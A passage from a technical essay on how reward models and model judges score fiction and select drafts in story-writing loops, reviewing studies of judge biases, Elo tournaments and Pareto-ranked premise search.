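| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two model responses | The public | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Average of the five | | | | 64.3 | 74.3 |

Other general models scored close to chance or below it. o1 averaged 51.7%, DeepSeek-R1 46.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. GPT-4o chose the human passage in only 7.5% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs.

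The reward model's ten-point lead comes entirely from two of the five sources, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. In Synthetic Mirror, the human passage is always the better one, so a program can score 100% by recognising machine-written text without assessing quality, as a commercial AI detector did. In LAMP, the test pairs are the same kind of edited paragraph as the training pairs. On the other three sources, o3 averaged 71% and the reward model 66%. The reward model has learned what these editors fix in machine prose, which is useful for a loop whose drafts all come from a machine, but it isn't a general measure of writing quality.

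Preferences learned from Reddit did not transfer to this benchmark. Fein and colleagues tested their best model on the same five sources, and it matched about 52% of the judgments overall. It did clearly better than chance only on Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages and the model matched 67% of the judgments.

### Choosing among revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their reward model on the task it would perform in a loop. They started with 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing. For each draft, a model trained on the LAMP edits wrote 20 revisions. The reward model scored them, and the team dropped any that scored below the original. Nine experienced writers, recruited through leading creative writing programmes, then ranked sets of three texts: the original, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. Three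 writers ranked each set.

The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. A random revision averaged 2.09 and the original 2.26, so most of the improvement over the original came from picking the highest-scoring revision. This is good evidence that best-of-N with a suitable reward model can produce text that skilled readers prefer, at least for short passages and with these two older models as writers.

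Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time, but this depended heavily on the gap between the scores. When two texts were within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than 3 points. Some of the disagreement on close pairs must come from the writers, because the scores matched the majority of three writers more often than they matched any one of them.

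Small gaps are common when a loop improves a story one change at a time. In a separate test, the team applied the LAMP editors' changes to a paragraph one by one, and each change raised the median score by 0.2 points, so the score was sensitive enough to register single edits by an expert. But when two drafts differ by only 0.2, the chance that a writer prefers the higher-scoring one is close to even. If adding Morag's wick raises the score by 0.2, the loop will keep the change whether or not a reader would prefer the new draft.

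### When both texts are competent

A judge can often pick the better text in a pair by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove that shortcut. They collected 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, across genres from fiction to advertising, and discarded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. The preferences are those of 11 annotators with experience of creative work, who trained for eight hours on a common scale from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least one point.

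Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 65.7% in English, while o3 got 48.1%. The generative reward model RM-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, reached 81.8% in English. The paper presents this as a success for generative reward models, but the other two models of this type scored 56.8% and 62.5%.

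The averages also need some caution. Two conventional models have identical results in every English genre, which is probably a copying error. Accuracy also varies widely between genres. One model scored 18% on Chinese poetry, but the percentages suggest that this genre had only about 11 pairs. The low overall scores are harder to dismiss. Most of these models were of little use for choosing between two competent pieces of writing when neither had obvious errors.

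The newest results for open reward models are in between. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public models, which agreed with LitBench's votes 57% to 70% of the time and with the public's choices in LM Arena 53% to 59% of the time. One of them, a larger RM-R1 model, scored 65% on LitBench, while a smaller RM-R1 model had scored 81.8% on other pairs. The paper's own best model scored 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on LM Arena. Its training data included LitBench pairs along with maths, code and general conversation, whereas a model trained on LitBench alone reached 78%. Training a judge for many purposes seems to make it somewhat worse at predicting what one group of readers likes.

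### Single scores or comparisons

*Pointwise* scoring rates one story at a time, while *pairwise* scoring compares two. The usual argument for pairs is that people find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to decide whether a story deserves a 6 or a 7. One reader may give Morag's story 2 out of 5 and Anders's story 3, while a more generous reader gives them 4 and 5. The readers disagree about both grades, but both rate Anders's story one point higher.

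*EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how well annotators agreed on the scores of single stories with how well they agreed on the difference in score between two stories. It used HANNA, a collection of stories that people rated from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Agreement on differences was higher for coherence (0.590, against 0.484 for single scores) and relevance to the prompt (0.567, against 0.504), about the same for empathy and engagement, and slightly lower for complexity. Since the annotators apparently rated the stories one at a time, the gains probably come from cancelling out differences in how harshly they graded. The results don't show how well people would agree if they compared two stories directly.

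EvolvR is an evaluator that learns from comparisons and from model-generated reasoning that starts from human scores. For each of 80,000 pairs of stories, a language model received both stories, the scores people had given them for one quality, and a persona such as an academic, an artist or a sharp-tongued reader. It then wrote an argument that led to those scores. Using five personas and both orders of each pair produced 800,000 arguments, many of them poor.

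A program then discarded any argument whose final scores differed from the human ones. The model rewrote the rest to make them clearer, and the program checked the scores again. To test for vagueness, the team replaced the scores at the end of each argument with ones that contradicted it and asked the model to find the problem. If the model didn't find it, the team discarded the argument as too vague to support any particular verdict. Finally, the team kept only arguments that made the human scores the model's most probable answer. About 536,000 arguments remained, and the team used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

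On HANNA, the evaluator trained on pairs of stories gave scores that had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores. The same model reached 0.52 when trained on arguments about single stories and 0.19 without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, reached 0.50. Training on pairs also worked better for four other base models. On a collection that EvolvR had not trained on, the correlation was 0.50 for five-sentence stories but only 0.21 for stories written to prompts, so the evaluator may need new human ratings for each kind of fiction.

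EvolvR scores a story by pairing it with four random others, in both orders, and combining the eight results. This takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but it still takes eight readings where a pointwise judge takes one. Wang and colleagues also tried pairing each story with itself, which gives the evaluator nothing to compare it with, and the correlation fell only from 0.62 to 0.60. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training on pairs, and a loop could use the trained evaluator to grade stories one at a time. A loop that does collect comparisons can use them to rank stories with a system such as Elo, which is used to rate chess players.

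Using EvolvR as the reward for training a story writer improved its stories slightly. Four professional screenwriters gave the original model's stories an average of 3.46 out of 5, compared with 3.54 after training with a pointwise reward model and 3.59 after training with EvolvR. Wang and colleagues call the improvement moderate and attribute its limited size to noise in the evaluator and differences between the stories the evaluator was trained on and the new ones.

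The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should reason before it answers. Reasoning helped in EvolvR, but in LitBench it lowered the accuracy of generative reward models from about 78% to 72%, and Ying and colleagues found no general advantage for reasoning models as judges. The quality of the reasoning may explain the difference. LitBench's models learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, while EvolvR's filters removed a third of the arguments. No experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered reasoning on the same votes.

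A right answer is also weak evidence of good reasoning when there are only two options. Li and colleagues therefore gave their reward model extra credit during training if its critique covered the points that a human critic would raise:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three right, one missing and one wrong earns 6/9, or 0.67. The critique earns credit only when the final choice is correct. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques that came with correct choices on a set of general assistant tasks with the human critic's main argument. Without the critique credit, 26% did not match, and with it, 17% did not. This matters for any loop that passes the judge's comments to the writer, because a judge can pick the right story and still recommend the wrong revision.

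### Predicting the real next chapter

Some signals can be computed without anyone judging the story. A program can count words, as *POLARIS* does to check length, or measure novelty by comparing vectors that represent the stories' meanings. Neither measures how good a story is. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) comes closer to measuring quality with a calculation that uses published novels as the standard.

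Their system plans the next chapter of an existing book. A model reasons about an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next chapter, then writes a detailed plan. A second, frozen model measures how predictable the real next chapter is without the plan and with it. A good plan should make the author's words more predictable.

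The measure of surprise is *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With x for the story information, a for the plan and y for the real chapter, the improvement is:

I = (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)) × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The first threshold is low because useful plans are rare at the start. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter slightly harder to predict.

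The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters to plan chapters, using 1,004 chapters from 22 books published in 2024 or later to reduce the risk that the model had already seen them. They did not train the model that turned the plans into chapters. People who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. From their choices, the team estimated a 76.5% chance that a reader would prefer a chapter written with the trained model's plan to one written with no plan, and a 64.7% chance that they would prefer it to one written with an untrained model's plan. Each estimate rests on only 20 comparisons. The advantage over no plan was large for creativity and language but close to zero for plot, which is odd for a method that trains planning.

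The reward is based on the improvement in perplexity, which also correlated weakly with people's preferences (0.33 over 60 comparisons). *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the same reward in its work on next chapters.

This signal reflects the published author's taste, which is a high standard. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to a generated one. But the reward favours only the choices the author made. If the keeper in a novel opens the letter, a plan in which the keeper burns it will probably earn nothing, however good the resulting chapter might be. The calculation also needs a real next chapter, so it can help train a planner on existing books but can't choose between two new drafts of Morag's story. The loop still needs a reward model or a judge for that.

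## Errors of model judges on prose

Model judges make some mistakes even before a loop starts selecting for high scores. Several experiments have measured these mistakes on sentences, short stories and comments about stories, and some matter more to a loop than others.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He started with a simple text that began "The man walked down the street. It was raining." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words related to the body, film noir or technical jargon. The most extreme were close to meaningless, such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Over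 many repetitions, the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on.

The tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so the error lasted through several releases. *POLARIS* also used GPT-5.4 as one of the models that evaluated its long stories. The article gives no average scores, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. OpenAI has released newer models since.

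Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases could also have entered later training data. Either way, new tests of this kind should use newly written nonsense.

Earlier models also had this weakness. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) reported that models rated grammatical but empty sentences, such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity", as deeper than they were.

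*What is Good?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In 30 samples of a model's reasoning about the quality of different kinds of writing, clear, accurate news prose got only 6 out of 10, while aesthetically risky literary prose got 9 or 10 and was praised in words such as "evocative" and "resonant". The model apparently gave high scores for signs of deliberate choice and little credit for the absence of mistakes. Heilig's nonsense is full of such signs, since hardly any word in it is the expected one. A judge that scores this way might well prefer "She interred it among the dormant wicks" to a plain sentence saying that Morag put the letter in a drawer.

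The model's reasoning was also 25% longer when it classified a text wrongly. Hard cases probably cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, but the extra reasoning did not correct the mistakes. This fits Heilig's finding that switching reasoning on did not remove the error.

### Stories by models and by people

Most drafts in a loop are competent, so nonsense is an extreme test. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, uses ordinary short stories from 60 models and 60 people. Each story had at most five sentences and had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. After stories that were far too short or too long were dropped, 431 remained.

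Three groups rated the stories from 1 to 5 and guessed who had written them. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, who did not know which stories came from a model. The non-experts were 96 people recruited online, and the model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Judges | Creativity of people's stories | Creativity of models' stories | Correct guesses about the author | Effect of more unique words | Effect of being unlike the other stories |
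|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% | 0.42 | −0.58 |

The last two columns come from a statistical analysis that predicts the creativity ratings from six measured features of each story. A positive number means ratings rise with the feature. The model judges seem to reward a large vocabulary and mark down stories that differ from the rest, while the experts reward such stories and ignore vocabulary.

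The table doesn't establish that the judges prefer stories for being long or similar to one another. The models' stories were both longer and more alike than the people's, and the analysis did not include authorship as a separate feature. If the judges preferred the models' stories for some other reason, the analysis would still show a preference for length and similarity. A loop usually chooses between two drafts by a model, and it isn't clear from these numbers that the judge would pick the longer one.

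Ismayilzada and colleagues also scored the stories by calculation, and these measures mostly favoured people. To measure surprise, they computed D(i), which describes how far apart in meaning the words of sentence i are, and followed it through the n sentences of a story:

surprise = 2 / (n − 1) × Σ |D(i) − D(i−1)|

The formula adds up the changes in how scattered the vocabulary is from each sentence to the next. It can miss a plot turn written in everyday words. The experts' ratings agreed with the automatic measures mainly on how much a story differed from the others. The ratings were only weakly linked to surprise (0.09) and had no clear link to novelty. The measures support the experts' overall verdict but are a rough check on it.

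Some of the disagreement may come from how much each group had read. The two experts each read all 431 stories, while the non-experts each rated about 14, from a set of 273 that were rated five times each. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the people's stories. Nobody can notice that from a single story. Similarly, a judge that grades each lighthouse draft in a separate prompt can't detect that half the population opens with the same phrase.

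The model judges also rated originality, surprise and effectiveness, and their ratings for the four qualities were highly correlated, at 0.92 to 0.99. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.89 for experts and 0.64 to 0.74 for non-experts. A rubric built on those qualities and scored by these judges would therefore give a loop little more information than a single grade, and changing the weights would hardly change which stories the loop kept.

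### Authorship labels

These judges favoured stories by models when they had to guess the author, but telling a judge that a model wrote the story has the opposite effect. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. They gave four models the same text of each story, labelled as written by a person, by an AI, or by both together. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label, starting fresh each time, for a total of 3,600 responses.

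| Question | Human label | AI label | Human and AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 5.25 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 2.55 | 3.14 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.64 | 3.90 |
| Contains violence (share answering yes) | 33.0% | 30.7% | 29.0% |

The authorship label affected judgments of taste most. It made no substantial difference to answers about the story's contents, such as whether it contained violence or discrimination against women. When the label credited an AI working with a person instead of an AI alone, ratings for beauty and excitement mostly recovered, but the story's judged chance of winning a prize recovered only about halfway.

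The four models were gpt-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, all now small or old. ChatGPT's differences were often too small to be statistically significant, and three stories in one style are a narrow sample. However, no result clearly showed the opposite bias. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) concerns the same kind of bias in both people and models, so the judges may have learned it from human writing about art.

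If every candidate in a loop is labelled as AI-written, the judge's penalty for AI authorship applies to all of them and the ranking should stay roughly the same. The penalty does harm when the population mixes labelled human passages with model drafts. It also does harm when the loop runs until a story reaches a fixed grade, such as 8, because a judge told that it is reading AI fiction may never give that grade. Leaving the author out of the prompt avoids both problems.

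### A judge's own writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. It is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own text because that text is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a paper on judging image captions, raises this objection to an earlier experiment that only asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's.

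*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets around it by comparing judges. For comments on stories written by a model from family G, it calculates:

Δ = win rate given by the judge from family G − average win rate given by the other judges

Suppose a Gemma judge prefers Gemma's comments in 60% of comparisons. If the other judges prefer them in 59%, Δ is only 1 point and the comments are probably just good, but if the others prefer them in 40%, the judge is favouring its own family. The measured differences were small: 3.80 points for Gemma, 2.63 for LLaMA and −2.78 for Qwen, which preferred its own family's comments less often than the other judges did.

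This measure misses any preference that all the judges share. If every model overrates the style of machine-written comments, the other judges' average contains the same error, and subtracting that average cancels it. A comparison with human work can reveal such a preference.

In the 60-model experiment, the three model judges preferred the models' stories, while the experts preferred those written by people. Only ten of the 60 models came from the companies behind the judges, so self-preference can't explain much of that gap, but a general preference for machine prose could.

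One proposed explanation for self-preference is that a judge favours text it finds easy to predict. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this on 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by an older, non-reasoning model from the same company. It measured the perplexity of the stories for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3 and GPT-4o's 9.5, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged 8.9 and DeepSeek-V3's 5.1. The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, so predictability can't explain why the judging favoured the reasoning models. None of the stories came from a Llama model, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge reads its own work.

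A judge's preference for its own writing is less of a problem when the same model writes every candidate in the loop. If the preference raises all the scores equally, the ranking doesn't change, just as it doesn't when an AI label lowers them all equally. The preference matters when the loop mixes drafts from several models, or when the judge decides whether the loop's best story is as good as a published one.

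### Length and order

Recent evidence about length is mixed. In *LitBench*, Reddit readers favoured longer stories, and the model judges in the five-sentence experiment gave higher ratings to stories with more unique words. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* found slightly positive correlations between word count and the judge's preference within each of two companies, at 0.19 and 0.24, but both were too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation across both companies was −0.34 because of a difference between them. GPT-5's stories were on average 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's, while DeepSeek-R1's were 95 words longer than DeepSeek-V3's.

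Any bias towards length is therefore small in these stories, which were all around 500 words long. A loop can produce much larger differences in length if nothing limits the drafts. The writer who asked for 500 words about a lighthouse can enforce that limit with a word count instead of relying on the judge.

The order of two texts in a prompt can also change the verdict, as several experiments summarised in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* found for judges in general. If a judge picks the first of two equally good drafts 60% of the time, and the prompt always puts the current champion first, an equally good challenger wins only 40% of the time and the old draft survives too often. Randomising the order removes this advantage on average, although single verdicts remain unreliable. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as Fein and colleagues did,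 removes most of the effect but doubles the number of judge calls.

### Random error and shared bias

Order shows that the same flaw can be either noise or bias, depending on the set-up. The distinction decides what a loop can gain by asking more often. A judge's score for one story has three parts:

score = q + b + e

Here q is the story's true quality, and b is the bias, the error that is the same each time this judge reads this story. The random error, e, differs between readings. If e has a typical size of σ, averaging n scores reduces it to σ / √n but leaves b unchanged.

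In an invented example, the plain draft of the lighthouse story deserves a 7 and the ornate draft a 6, but the judge adds 2 points for ornament, so on average it gives the ornate draft an 8. Its random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge wrongly picks the ornate draft 76% of the time when it scores each draft once, and 99% of the time when it averages ten scores for each. Without the bonus for ornament, averaging ten scores would have raised the chance of the right choice from 76% to 99%.

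Such a bias can persist even when many responses are averaged. In the experiment with authorship labels, each average came from 1,200 responses, which left almost no random error, but the gap between labels remained. Heilig's results were also consistent over many repetitions.

Using several different models as judges helps only with the errors they do not share. For a panel of m judges that each read a story n times, the average squared error is:

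error² = B² + τ² / m + σ² / (m × n)

B is the bias that all the judges share on a particular story, and τ is the typical size of the quirks that belong to one judge alone. Adding judges shrinks the second and third terms but doesn't change B. A judge that is generous to every story doesn't change the ranking if it scores every candidate. In a study by Rospocher and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini generally gave higher ratings than Gemma and LLaMA did, so a loop that sent half its drafts to ChatGPT and the other half to LLaMA would favour the first half.

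The 60-model experiment suggests that B can be large. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 come from three different companies, yet they agreed with one another more closely on the four qualities (0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the two experts did (0.62 to 0.90). This agreement would have given a writer who saw only the models' grades good reason to trust them, but the models reversed the experts' verdict on which group wrote more creatively.

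*SAGE* (2026) had models interpret literature in several rounds, with checks for missing evidence and for meanings projected onto the text. It reached more than 94% agreement between evaluations, but leaves open whether other model families would reach the same level.

Each source of error needs a different test. A writer can estimate σ by having the judge score the same story twenty times, and can get some idea of τ by trying judges from other companies. Measuring B requires human readers, because any model added to the panel may have the same bias.

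### Readers make mistakes too

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Henry Shevlin, who helps run a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, said of Heilig's results that it was not clear humans were very different. A fair test would have people rate the same sentences, but The Star mentions no such ratings.

Other experiments partly support Shevlin. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* cites research in which people rated poems by GPT-3.5 as highly as works by famous poets. The non-experts in the 60-model experiment preferred the models' stories, as the model judges did. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to a prompted model's 82.7% of the time, while lay readers had no clear preference, choosing the human text 44.0% of the time. But those lay readers often praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow, which is different from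 liking nonsense like Heilig's.

People also disagree when they notice the same things. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), readers of short novel fragments agreed about which phrases stood out but sometimes disagreed about how literary they were. Obscurity alone doesn't prove that writing is bad. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated poems by people and by AI. They thought modern poems by people made about as little sense as nonsense poems by people, but still recognised the nonsense poems as less serious.

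Whether a judge is wrong therefore depends partly on who the story is for. If the lighthouse story is meant for people who will read it once on a phone, the model judges' preference for the models' stories could be a fair prediction of what those people would choose. But when the team asked the non-experts how they told the two kinds of story apart, they described AI stories as "wordy" and "hard to read", with "lots of pointless adjectives", even though they had rated such stories as more creative. This suggests that a quick rating leaves out part of what a reader thinks.

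Human mistakes also vary more from one person to the next. Agreement among the non-experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, well below that of the model judges. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste, but a second reader adds a partly independent opinion, while a second reading by the same model mostly repeats the first. Wide disagreement among readers can also show a writer that a story divides its audience, which nearly identical grades from three models would not reveal.

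Expert readers have biases too, and a general dislike of machine prose would make them a poor check on a judge. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* gives some reason to think its experts were responding to the writing rather than to its source. After the researchers trained a model on high-quality books, the experts preferred its prose to the human writing 62.2% of the time.

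## Choosing which stories survive

In every generation, a loop has to select which drafts to keep, even though its judge makes mistakes. In the lighthouse run, the writer scored each draft once and kept the top three. Two systems built for fiction use more elaborate rules. AlphaWrite has a judge compare drafts in pairs, then ranks them by their wins and losses. StorySpark scores each premise on three criteria and keeps premises with different strengths instead of reducing the three scores to one.

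### AlphaWrite's tournament

*AlphaWrite* (Toby Simonds, 2025) applied an evolutionary loop to whole stories. In the sample configuration from the project's documentation, *AlphaEvolve Writing*, a model writes ten stories, and each starts with a rating of 1500. A judge compares stories two at a time using a rubric, and the program updates both ratings after each verdict. After 50 rounds, the program picks the three highest-rated stories, and the model writes two variants of each. The three originals and their six variants make up the next generation. The sample settings allow five iterations.

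The first drafts can follow different instructions. One sample prompt asks for the psychological insight of Virginia Woolf and another for the sparse prose of Ernest Hemingway. This gives the judge a varied set of drafts, but if the Woolf imitation wins, this may only show that the judge prefers Woolf.

The ratings use the Elo system. Before a match between stories A and B, the program calculates A's expected score from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

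E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the match, the program compares the expected score with the actual one, s_A, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

new R_A = R_A + K × (s_A − E_A)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets how far one match can move a rating, and the sample value is 32. If two new stories both have 1500 points, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16. Unexpected results change ratings more. A story rated 1600 gains 8 points for beating one rated 1400, but loses 24 if the judge prefers the lower-rated one.

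Simonds tested the loop with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, as the writer. People preferred the evolved stories to the model's initial stories 72% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 79%), and to stories from a baseline that prompted the model several times in sequence 62% of the time (53% to 70%). Intervals this wide imply about 120 comparisons for each result. If most of the comparisons came from a few prompts or readers, the real uncertainty is larger.

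The evidence that evolved stories are preferred to initial ones is fairly convincing, but their advantage over sequential prompting could be very small. Neither result shows whether evolution works better than generating many stories and picking the best. With the sample settings, five generations produce 34 stories, ten in the first generation and six in each of the next four. A fair test would compare the evolved story with the winner of a tournament among 34 independent drafts, since that winner might also beat a typical first draft 72% of the time.

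### How far to trust an Elo ranking

If each of the 50 rounds is a single match, the ten stories play ten matches each on average, which is few for K = 32. If all ten were equally good and every verdict were a coin toss, the program would still report a top three, because luck alone would move a typical story about 40 points from 1500 by the end.

Suppose one story is better and wins 60% of its matches. Over ten matches its rating rises by only about 25 points on average, so it reaches the top three about half the time, compared with 30% for a story with no advantage. A smaller K would reduce the rating swings but also slow the better story's rise, so the remedy is to run more matches.

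Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A beats B and then loses the rematch. A rises to 1516, then drops 17.5 points because it was the favourite, and finishes at 1498.5 to B's 1501.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. The gap is small here, but it can matter in a long tournament because newer comparisons carry more weight than older ones, as *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out.

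In *LLMEval* (2023), which ranked language models, GPT-4 moved between first and third place when the researchers changed only the order of the same judgments, and the ranks were still fluctuating after 100,000 comparisons. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that Elo ratings were also sensitive to the settings users choose. A story loop can avoid the order problem by saving all its verdicts and fitting one Bradley-Terry model to them all, which requires no extra judging.

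That doesn't help when the judge's preferences are circular. A judge might prefer Morag's story to Anders's for its ending, Anders's to Ingrid's for the sound of its prose, and Ingrid's to Morag's for its joke. No set of ratings can agree with all three verdicts, so the top-rated story depends on which pairs the judge compares. Model judges have circular preferences, according to research cited in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026).

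*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) measures a judge's consistency by the number of these circles. If candidates are evenly spaced in quality and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the number of circles should grow only in proportion to the number of candidates, n, because most pairs in a large set are far apart and easy to judge. The maximum possible number grows with n³. A judge that produces many more circles than the formula predicts is probably not just reading one scale with random error. A story's plain win rate doesn't assume a single scale, but it is a fair measure only if the stories face similar opponents.

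Some verdicts also change when the two texts swap places. While evaluating StorySpark, Yang and colleagues had a model compare 5,600 pairs of premises in both orders. The answers conflicted for 2,331 pairs (42%), which they counted as ties. Most of the pairs were chosen to have similar ratings, so pairs with a wider gap would probably produce fewer conflicts. But a loop often has to compare close candidates, such as a story and its two variants. If it judges each pair in only one order, many of its 16-point gains will depend on which story came first in the prompt.

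### StorySpark's three scores

StorySpark starts from a theme, such as martial arts, and builds a premise in five steps, from background to twist. At each step the model writes several candidates for the next piece and adds new ones by mutation (70% of the time) or crossover. The judge scores each candidate's temporary premise from 0 to 100 for fascination (how much it makes someone want to read the story), completeness and originality.

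StorySpark uses *Pareto ranking* rather than averaging the three scores, because an average could discard an original but incomplete idea that a later piece would have completed. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates get rank 1. The program then sets them aside, gives rank 2 to the candidates that no other remaining candidate dominates, and so on.

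The table shows four invented twists for the premise about Morag and the letter.

| Twist | Fascination | Completeness | Originality | Average | Pareto rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last keeper was living under Ellis's name | 88 | 90 | 72 | 83.3 | 1 |
| Morag wrote the letter herself | 86 | 88 | 78 | 84.0 | 1 |
| The postmark is from next week | 80 | 70 | 91 | 80.3 | 1 |
| The letter is only a bill | 84 | 86 | 70 | 80.0 | 2 |

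Keeping the two twists with the highest average scores would drop the one about the postmark. Under Pareto ranking, that twist ties for first because no other twist is as original. The twist about the bill gets rank 2 because the one about the last keeper scores higher on all three criteria.

Rank also affects which candidates become parents. The chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

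w = (ε + d) / r

where r is its rank, d measures how much its text differs from the other candidates in the pool, and ε is a small constant that gives every candidate some chance. If two candidates are equally unusual, the one with rank 1 is twice as likely to become a parent as the one with rank 2.

After each step, StorySpark keeps the best candidates from every branch, meaning a premise as built so far, under a *reserved quota*. The remaining candidates from all branches compete for a *shared quota*. With six backgrounds, for example, each keeps two characters, and the remaining 60 characters compete for 12 shared places. A strong background can therefore take up more of the next round, but the reserved places guarantee even the weakest background at least four final premises over the whole search.

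The two quotas break ties differently. For the reserved places, candidates of equal rank are ordered by how different they are from one another, so the postmark twist would have a good chance. For the shared places, they are ordered first by average score, which would favour the twist in which Morag wrote the letter. Winners in the shared pool keep their own earlier pieces, so a character never moves to a new background.

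### The cost of the search

The number of branches grows at every step, and with it the number of partial premises to score. These are the default settings for one theme:

| Piece | Branches | Candidates per branch | Partial premises scored | Reserved places | Shared places | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Character | 6 | 12 | 72 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
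| Event | 24 | 9 | 216 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Ending | 72 | 6 | 432 | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Twist | 144 | 6 | 864 | 144 | 144 | 288 |

The judge scores 1,602 partial premises and then the 288 final ones, or 1,890 in all. More than half of the partial scores go to twists. The model must write each of these premises before the judge can score it, which doubles the calls to 3,780. Writing the candidate pieces takes about 1,300 more. The total is roughly 5,100 calls per theme, or 18 per final premise, not counting retries or rejected candidates.

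Each scoring call needs little compute because a premise is only about a sentence long, and the same call returns the comments that guide the next mutation. AlphaWrite makes fewer calls but processes much more text. Under the same assumption of one match per round, five generations take 250 calls, each comparing two stories. If each story is 500 words, the judge processes 250,000 words to choose among 34 stories that total 17,000 words.

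A StorySpark user who needs one premise rather than 288 could shrink the quotas. With two places per branch at every step, the search would end with 32 premises. But fewer early ideas would survive until later pieces could make their value clear.

### StorySpark's results

Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 StorySpark premises with 1,000 from each of six other sources. The two closest were CPX, which shows the model a few examples and asks for complete premises, and MoPS, which combines pieces from a fixed inventory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote StorySpark's premises, guided its search and gave the main scores. Four people then rated 20 premises from each of StorySpark, MoPS and two older collections, without knowing the sources. The human test did not include CPX, the strongest rival in DeepSeek's scores.

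| Criterion | StorySpark, judge (0–100) | CPX, judge | MoPS, judge | StorySpark, people (1–5) | MoPS, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
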